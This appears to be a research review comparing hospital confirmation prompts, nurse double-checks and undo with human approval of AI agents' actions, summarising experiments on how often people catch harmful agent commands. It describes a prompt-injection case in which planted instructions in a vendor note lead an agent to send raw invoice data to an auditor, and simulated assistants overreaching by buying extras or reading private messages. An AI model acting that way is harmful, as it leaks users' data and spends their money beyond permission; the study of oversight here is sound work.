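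Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, compared laws that require two trips with laws that let women receive the information remotely and travel once. Two-trip laws reduced abortions by about 9%, raised births by about 1.5% and led to more abortions in the second trimester. One-trip laws had little effect. Since both types of law give women time to reflect, the difference suggests that the second trip causes most of the reduction by making abortions harder to get. Some women may still value the time to reflect, but its effect on the totals seems to be small.

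### Holds on suspicious payments

Fraud victims act on false information. A customer who believes that a caller is from the police may willingly transfer their savings, and the money is hard to get back. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. They must tell the customer about the delay.

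This hold differs from the waits for guns and divorces because it applies only to payments that look suspicious, and the bank is supposed to use the time, for example by phoning the customer or contacting the receiving bank. The hold may also free the victim from the fraudster's pressure, though a fraudster who stays on the phone can coach the victim through the bank's questions. A legitimate customer may miss a deadline on a house purchase because of the hold.

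It is unclear whether the power to hold payments has reduced losses. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that losses from scams in which victims make the transfer themselves rose 12% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. These totals don't isolate the effect of the holds, because in the month the power began, banks also became responsible for reimbursing most victims, which gave them another reason to stop fraud. A useful test would compare similar suspicious payments that banks did and did not hold, and count both the frauds stopped and the legitimate payments delayed.

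### When the decision comes up many times a day

The benefit of a gun waiting period carries over least to frequent decisions such as approving an AI agent's actions, because the wait works by letting an impulse fade, and an approver rarely has such an impulse. The drawbacks carry over much more. In the abortion studies, one extra trip was enough to delay or stop people who had already decided. An approver who faces a small burden fifty times a day also has a strong reason to avoid it. Chinese couples avoided the divorce waiting period by going to court, and gun waiting periods had less effect near the border with a state that had none. A user can similarly switch an agent to a mode that requires approval less often, or move to a product that never requires it.

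Payment holds are the closest model for approving an agent's actions, because the bank delays only suspicious payments and uses the time to investigate. The gun and divorce laws offer no evidence on whether people stay attentive when they are asked the same question every few minutes, because most people buy a handgun or divorce only a few times in their lives, if ever.

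## Trials of confirmation steps in hospitals and software

Approving an AI agent's actions for hours is much like the work doctors have done for years when ordering drugs and tests on a computer. They get almost every order right, occasionally make a dangerous mistake, and see the same kinds of prompt every day. Hospital computers also record what staff order, cancel and reorder, so researchers can test a confirmation step on real work.

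Confirming a hospital order is only partly comparable to approving an AI agent's action. A doctor who confirms an order knows what they meant to do and is mostly checking for their own slips, whereas an agent's approver is checking a proposal they didn't make and may not fully understand. Nurses who check each other's doses are closer to the approver's position.

### Orders for the wrong patient

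A doctor with several patients' records open can easily order a drug for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, counted these errors by searching order records for cases in which a clinician promptly cancels an order and then places it for a different patient. They checked 223 of these cases and confirmed 170 as wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports a rate of 58 per 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested that the average hospital had about nine such errors a year.

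The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians in three groups. One group ordered as usual. The second saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age, and had to click once to confirm the identity. The third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (plausible range 2% to 28%) and the typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The two ranges do not overlap. At the 2009 rate of 58 errors per 100,000 orders, the click would prevent about 9 of those errors and the typing about 23.

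A doctor can click to confirm without reading, but typing a patient's initials requires looking at or thinking about the patient. Typing also takes longer, adding 6.6 seconds to each session according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), so some of its advantage over clicking may come from the delay.

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues tested a prompt in five emergency departments in New York. It displayed the patient's full name, birth date and record number, and doctors could not close it for 2.5 seconds, according to The Hospitalist. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, and two years later they were still 25% below the original rate. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the prompt took up 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error averted, or about two minutes per shift. That time is well spent if the error would have sent a drug to the wrong patient,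 but not if the doctor would have noticed it a minute later anyway.

The 2016 emergency department project required staff to type the patient's initials and year of birth. Some staff said they noticed they had the wrong patient before typing anything. But the patient's details stayed visible at the top of the screen behind the prompt, so *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* warns that a hurried doctor could simply copy them.

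Hospitals have also reduced wrong-patient orders without adding a prompt. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department where some records displayed the patient's photograph. In a neonatal unit, Adelman's team replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson".

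| Change to the ordering system | Added time | Fall in wrong-patient orders | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm identity | One click | 16% | Randomised |
| Prompt that stays open for at least 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds or more | 30%, then 25% after two years | Before and after |
| Type initials, sex and age | 6.6 seconds | 40% | Randomised |
| Type initials and year of birth | 4.0 to 6.2 seconds | 35% | Before and after, over eight weeks |
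| Photograph on the record | None | 43% | Orders with and without a photograph |
| Distinctive names for newborns | None | 36% | Before and after |

The photograph result is less certain than it may appear in the table. Staff photographed fewer of the sickest patients, for whom doctors also made fewer wrong-patient orders. The reduction in these orders was 28% before adjusting for such differences, and 23% across the whole hospital after adjustment. However, *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of error with photographs in a children's hospital system. Helping doctors notice the wrong patient with a photograph may therefore work about as well as asking them to check, and it takes none of their time.

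All these studies count only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, so they miss orders for the wrong patient that nobody noticed. The prompts prevented slips, but the studies can't show how many of those slips would have harmed anyone.

### A block that worked too well

A stronger option is to block the order unless the doctor takes extra steps. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of such a block at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

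About half of the 1,971 clinicians in the trial used the new system. If they ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the computer blocked the order and showed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could bypass the block by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. The other clinicians got a warning call from a pharmacist, as before.

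The block had a large effect on prescribing. After 57% of the 194 blocks, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered a block. The hospitals' ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical.

The same board then stopped the trial early because the block had interfered with patients' treatment. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The medical records showed no infections or clots caused by these gaps in treatment.

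Of the 194 blocked orders, 111 ended the desired way. At the other group's rate, about 26 would have done so without the block, so the block changed roughly 85 decisions. It also disrupted necessary treatment four times, about once for every 21 changed decisions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much bleeding the changed decisions prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say measuring that would require a further review of medical records.

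In the terms used for agents, the block raised both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. A doctor may also treat a refusal as final, so that nobody follows up on the drug the patient still needs. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously", for cases where nothing could justify the order. An example is giving a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. Few actions by an AI agent are that clear-cut, since even deleting a database, which can be disastrous, is sometimes the purpose of the task.

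### What an override rate can show

Doctors can override most hospital alerts and carry on, roughly as a user does by pressing "Allow".

Doctors override many alerts, even carefully designed ones. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about a newer class of blood thinners. The researchers tested the alerts with users and limited them to cases where expert recommendations agreed. Prescribers changed their order in 83 of 243 cases (34%), which the researchers considered a high response.

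A high override rate does not prove that doctors have stopped reading the alerts. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts concern a real danger. A careful doctor changes those 10 orders and overrides the other 90 alerts. A careless doctor who changes 10 orders at random catches only one of the dangers on average. Both override 90% of alerts, and telling them apart requires reviewing the individual orders. Likewise, a user who approves 90% of an agent's requests may be careful or careless, and telling which requires reviewing the individual requests.

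Alerts can therefore help even if doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. Most of those that followed patients also reported better outcomes. Hospitals may be less inclined to publish studies of alerts that failed, so the full results are probably more mixed. The review also includes an alert that may have done harm. Surgical-site infections rose after a hospital introduced it to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

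### Checks by a second person

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. Each nurse is meant to work out the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. If the first nurse says "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?", the second is likely to see 5 milligrams of morphine even if the drug or dose is different.

In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, researchers report observing 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of those checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they went. The required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's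 instructions or hospital policy as an error.

The result was different where the second check was optional. Nurses who asked for one made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 among those who didn't. They may have asked when they were unsure, which is when another person's opinion is most useful. But they were also less likely to be doing other tasks at the time, and the researchers could not assign the checks at random.

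A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested what happens when nurses really do check independently. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses gave simulated doses that contained planted errors. Pairs checking independently caught 77.7% of the errors, against 66.3% for nurses checking alone. The benefit was confined to experienced nurses:

| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught with independent double-checking |
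|---|---|---|
| Five or more years of experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% (the difference could be chance) |

There were signs of social loafing, in which people try less hard when they share a task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Knowing that someone else would look seems to have made them less careful, so the second nurse had to catch errors that the first would have caught alone. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers planted more than one error for every two doses, which gave nurses good reason to stay alert. On a ward where errors that matter are much rarer, nurses would probably catch a smaller share of them, whether checking alone or in pairs.

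An earlier review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), had concluded that the evidence for double-checking was insufficient. A British study of cutting back routine double-checks, registered with ISRCTN (2026), a public registry of clinical research, estimates that double-checking costs the National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion. When mandatory double-checks ended for 4,417 children, neither errors nor deaths rose over 40 months, according to Hospital + Healthcare. Deaths from medication errors are so rare that this result is weak evidence about deaths, but errors should have risen if the checks had been catching many of them.

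A person approving an agent's action is usually like the second nurse who has already heard the answer. The agent's description of the action is always plausible and often correct, and the approver reads it before looking at the command, if they look at the command at all. Approval prompts can also leave no one taking responsibility for the action. A user may delegate more freely because a prompt will appear before anything serious happens, then approve the prompt because the agent has been right so far.

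### How people stop seeing a warning

People can habituate to a prompt without deciding to ignore it. If a warning appears fifty times and nothing bad follows, they process it less each time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that software developers who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may do so out of fatigue rather than a settled preference.

Habits can also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a study by Böhme and Köpsell (2010), which found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when these resemble familiar boilerplate. Someone seeing an agent's approval prompt for the first time may therefore already be in the habit of accepting such prompts. Yet people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effect of browser warnings depends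 strongly on their design.

Anderson, Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to look for habituation directly. When people saw the same security warnings each day for a working week, their attention declined, although it partly recovered overnight. It declined much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that phone apps request. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance changed.

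Changing how a prompt looks thus slows habituation but doesn't stop it. A bright orange border might get a user to look at a command, but it won't help them understand what the command does, and it will draw as much attention to harmless requests as to harmful ones.

### Rarity, specificity and the response required

The hospital trials only partly support the idea that people are less likely to habituate to rare prompts. Only 55 clinicians in the group triggered the Philadelphia block, about three and a half times each, but its effect began to decline after three months. They are unlikely to have habituated to this one alert after seeing it so few times. They may have learned how to get around it, or carried over habits from the other alerts they saw.

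By contrast, doctors in New York saw the identity prompt at every ordering session, and most of its effect lasted two years. Residents placed about half of the orders, and because new residents replace old ones, some doctors in the later figures may not have seen the prompt for long. Even so, a frequent prompt can keep working if it is short and the doctor already knows the answer. A doctor can answer "Is this the patient you meant?" in a moment, but answering "Is this script safe to run?" properly could take half an hour, and an approver who is asked that forty times a day will start guessing.

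Interventions aimed at specific mistakes are easier to defend than broad ones. The blood-thinner alerts and the Philadelphia block each targeted a few well-understood mistakes, and both changed many orders. Strom pointed out that very few of the possible drug interactions have proven clinical importance. If a system issues alerts for all of them, doctors learn that an alert usually means nothing. None of these trials compared a broad alert with a narrow one on the same orders, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

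The best evidence is about how people are made to confirm, because the wrong-patient trial assigned clicking and typing at random. Typing helped more because the doctor had to produce the patient's details rather than agree to them. Software designers similarly make people type a project's name before deleting it. This can stop someone who has opened the wrong project, but not someone who has the right name and has forgotten what the project contains. It also fails if people can copy the name from the screen. For an agent's action, it would be better to ask something the user can answer only by looking at the effects, such as which of the listed files is the most recent.

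A harder question still slows every legitimate action. A six-second delay is tolerable once per ordering session, but not before each of several hundred commands.

### The case for undo

A confirmation prompt comes before the action, which is a bad time to look for a mistake because the person still believes the action is right. People often notice the mistake immediately afterwards, when the wrong file disappears or the wrong name shows up on the screen. The designer Aza Raskin argued in 2007 that software should therefore offer undo instead of a warning wherever it can. Once pressing "Yes" has become part of the habit of deleting something, people confirm the mistake before thinking about it, and a more insistent warning only adds another step to the habit.

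Hospital records show how often people catch their own errors just after acting. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined 21.4 million orders placed over a year in a large health system. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them, or 1.8%, within 30 minutes. In 112,114 of these cases they soon placed the same order again with a detail changed, such as the dose or frequency, and in another 11,537 they placed it for a different patient. Not every cancellation corrects a mistake, and in an earlier study the paper cites, 66% of the medication orders that doctors cancelled within 45 minutes were errors.

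Undo takes time only from people who use it, while a prompt takes time from everyone. In that health system, a prompt on every order would have interrupted about 55 orders for each one that the clinician cancelled within half an hour. At five seconds each, the prompts would have taken nearly 30,000 hours of staff time in the year. With undo, people also have no prompt to get used to.

The chance to cancel has to last long enough for the person to notice the mistake. When Spector and colleagues followed cancellations for up to 12 hours, a little over half came within the first 30 minutes, so a half-hour window would have missed many of the rest. Undo also doesn't help with a mistake that nobody notices. This is a bigger problem for an agent's user than for a doctor, because the doctor typed the order, while the user may never look at the folder the agent changed.

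Undo and confirmation also suit different actions. A mail program that can restore deleted messages doesn't need a confirmation prompt before each deletion. Without it, users see fewer prompts, and those they do see are more likely to matter. But if a doctor cancels an order after the nurse has given the injection, the record is corrected but the patient has already received the drug.

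## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's harmful actions

Three experiments published between August and October 2026 had people supervise an AI agent, unlike the hospital trials. The researchers planted mistakes in what the agent proposed or produced, and participants caught 14% to 60% of them.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argued that approving so many actions leads to "approval fatigue". In August the company made auto mode, an automated reviewer, the default on most plans, and supported the decision with the largest of the three experiments.

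Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

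| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points.

The testers caught six of the 116 harmful commands that the automated reviewer allowed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's. The commands that the software missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a person a weak backup.

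Letting the person overrule the software would be much worse. If the automated reviewer had passed the 937 commands it flagged as suspicious to the testers to decide on, and they had responded as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 137 of them. People might take more care over a prompt that software has flagged, but the experiment didn't test that.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation, but it could also be a sensible response to experience. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are and then sees n harmless ones in a row. By a standard rule of probability, they should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(n + 2), which is 14% after five harmless prompts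 and 2% after 50.

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, though, because testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early on. On these figures, shorter sessions would have raised the overall rate only to about that level.

### What the tester study leaves open

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change that lets customers run it for longer without interruption, so an independent replication would be useful. The design also has more specific weaknesses.

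The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer working on a real project may read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. Their skill is also unclear, which matters because someone who can't read a command can't tell that it is dangerous. The post calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers".

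The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, since each tester met only one dangerous command. The researchers apparently didn't assign session length at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case the fall would partly reflect who was left. An experiment could separate this from the effect of answering more prompts by randomly choosing the dangerous prompt's position for each tester and counting everyone assigned to each position.

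The post omits how often the testers refused legitimate prompts, which is its biggest gap. If they also refused 13.6% of those, they were no better than chance at telling harmful prompts from legitimate ones. They probably refused fewer, since Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. Compared with 3%, a catch rate of 13.6% shows some ability to tell the two apart, and a rate of 5% shows almost none.

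The automated reviewer's 89% also depends on the test. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures showing that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of the agent's real "overeager" actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the reviewer missed 81%.

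Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice depends on people reviewing much more carefully than the testers did.

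### An assistant that does more than the user asked

The 60% catch rate mentioned at the start comes from Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which instead studied 113 people who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The interface described every action in plain language.

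Participants in one group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach refused when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
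|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 39% | 60% | 60% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 33% | 40% |

The people who approved every action wrongly refused about 6% of the necessary ones, so they could clearly tell the two kinds apart.

The second design resembles systems in which software flags an action and a person decides. The model flagged all seven overreach actions. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. Participants kept nearly all of the necessary actions but approved 46% of the overreach. They knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but this doesn't seem to have made them stricter than people who had to approve everything.

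The third design did worst. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions ran because of an "allow" rule.

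For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose the rule "ask", and 17 of those 23 let the assistant read their private messages. The assistant didn't need to look at any private information, so "never" would have been a safe rule.

It is unclear why people with rules approved more often. Those who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, so the people answering them were more permissive, but that can't explain the whole difference. For the $12 travel insurance, 31 of the 35 participants had chosen "ask", and 19 of them approved it. Even if the other four had all been asked and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the two groups felt they had, so feeling in control was a poor indicator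 of how well they were protected.

Yan recruited some extra participants only for the third design, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample.

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Yan counted an uninvited action as overreach even if the user would have welcomed it. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. Excluding that action raises their catch rate from 60% to 68%. But people in the group with rules sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they had said which kinds of action the assistant should never take. They were then asked to approve such actions 56 times, and did so 24 times. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have clicked without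 thinking.

### Confident approval of faulty code

In both of these experiments, people judged a proposed action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had people judge finished work, with no time limit. The 36 participants, who all knew some Python, used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, meaning one that the checks didn't catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

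Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent whether the code was right. But they ran a test related to the task's particular requirements in only 40 cases, and a test produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In the billing task, entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

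This failure differs from clicking "Allow" without reading the request, and slowing people down wouldn't necessarily fix it. People who fixed a defect spent longer on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those who didn't, but finding and repairing a defect takes time. Skill also seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

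Feedback may help people catch defects. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked equally often in both rounds but recognised the defects more often in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also found that people who read through an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

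### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they judged | Share harmful or faulty | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Commands from a coding agent | One prompt per session, so under 2% in sessions of more than 50 prompts | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action approved | 34 people outside the software industry | Everyday actions described in plain language | 39% | 60% | 6% |
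| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew some Python | Finished code | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% | Not reported |

Each of the differences in the table could affect the catch rate. "Read your private messages" is easy to understand, while a harmful command can look like ordinary code. People in Yan's first group made only 18 decisions and spent about eight seconds on each. They also saw an overreach action within the first six, so they soon learned that this assistant needed watching. Anthropic's testers saw only ordinary prompts before the dangerous one.

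The definition of a harmful action also varies. Anthropic used commands that it considered clearly dangerous, and Yan used actions that were merely uninvited. Careful people can disagree about such labels. When Turan had reviewers rate 125 coding agents' actions as risky or not, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Stakes probably don't explain why the catch rates differed between the experiments, because no participant could lose real money or files. But low stakes may have reduced all three rates. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if a task were serious.

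### Rare targets are easier to miss

Prevalence is a particularly plausible explanation, because psychologists have studied its effect on other searches for two decades. In an experiment by Wolfe et al. (2005), described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%. This low-prevalence effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

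The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to say that a target is there and search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence for both. When targets are rare, people raise fewer false alarms as well as finding fewer targets, and they look at fewer objects before giving up. People who keep giving the same answer can also start giving it too quickly out of motor habit, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence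 targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to moments when attention had drifted from the task.

By a rough calculation, prevalence could account for most of the gap between Yan's 60% and Anthropic's 13.6%. In the experiment by Wolfe and co-authors, the odds of missing a target (misses divided by catches) rose from 0.075 to 0.43, nearly sixfold. The odds in Yan's first group were 0.68. Multiplying them by the same factor gives 3.9, or a catch rate of about 21%. A factor measured on pictures may not apply to permission prompts, so this shows only that the effect could be large enough.

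The testers' missing false refusal rate would help to check this explanation. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, each action arouses some level of suspicion, and the reviewer refuses any action above a cut-off. Suspicion follows a bell curve for legitimate actions and another, centred higher, for harmful ones. The distance between the two curves is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

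where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A change in the cut-off alters both rates but not d′, which measures how well the reviewer can tell the actions apart.

For Yan's first group, d′ is about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers could tell harmful actions from legitimate ones as well as that group but were more reluctant to refuse, their 13.6% catch rate would imply that they wrongly refused only about one legitimate prompt in 550. If they instead refused 3% of legitimate prompts, the rate at which users refuse all prompts in ordinary work, their d′ would be about 0.8. That would mean they were worse at recognising danger, perhaps because they weren't reading the commands or didn't understand them.

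However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect in a medical search task, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. A clearly dangerous command should also be easy to recognise for anyone who reads it and knows the language. Catch rates also did not rise with prevalence across Yan's three designs. Overreach made up 39%, 52% and 70% of the prompts, and participants refused 60%, 33% and 54% of it. But the designs differed in other ways too, and all three prevalence levels are far above the level at which psychologists find the most misses.

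No experiment with AI agents appears to have varied prevalence alone, so its role in these results remains a hypothesis. It would be simple to test. Researchers could show everyone the same dangerous commands, randomly assign people to see them in one of every five prompts or one of every hundred, and also count refusals of legitimate prompts.

If the hypothesis is right, the search experiments suggest that higher stakes should help somewhat. Larger rewards for finding rare targets improve detection, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. Forcing people to slow down looks less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection was inserting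 bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

An agent could similarly show its user an occasional fake dangerous command and reveal afterwards whether they caught it. The effect on attention might fade quickly, however. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Just six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If attention does fade that fast, the fake commands would have to come often, and each one would add another prompt.

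## Experiments on what approvers are shown and when they are asked

A person can refuse a harmful action only if the prompt reveals the harm, and often it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 31 of the 290 reports it examined partly to prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Prompts that show a command's effects might therefore help people catch more harmful actions without trying harder.

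### Four screens for the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested this idea, partly with requests that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The action is forbidden only because of the file's history, since the agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

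Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. The most basic screen showed a short description of the action, and another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller version also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The last screen contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence. The user's restriction, "summary totals only", appeared at the top, followed by the pending transfer and a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People could open the logged events behind that statement. The screen didn't label the action a violation, so they still had to compare it with the restriction themselves.

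Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six benign ones:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

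People with the fuller screens also refused more benign requests, so some of the improvement may be extra caution. The measure d′ helps separate caution from the ability to tell unsafe requests from benign ones. With the short description, people caught 45% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 8.3% of benign ones, a d′ of about 1.3. With the consequence screen, people caught 76% and wrongly refused 14.2%. At the earlier d′, refusing 14.2% of benign requests would mean catching only about 57% of unsafe ones, so people with the consequence screen were also better at telling the two apart.

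Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing people the full log instead of the short description, which lowered the rate by 22.5 percentage points. Reorganising the log around the consequence lowered it by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

That range is wide because the comparison is based on 39 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the log and 29 out of 120 with the consequence screen. A gap of ten could easily be chance even if all the decisions were independent. They weren't independent because each person judged six unsafe requests, so two unusually trusting people in the log group could account for the whole gap. By a standard calculation, a study would need about four times as many people to detect a difference of this size reliably.

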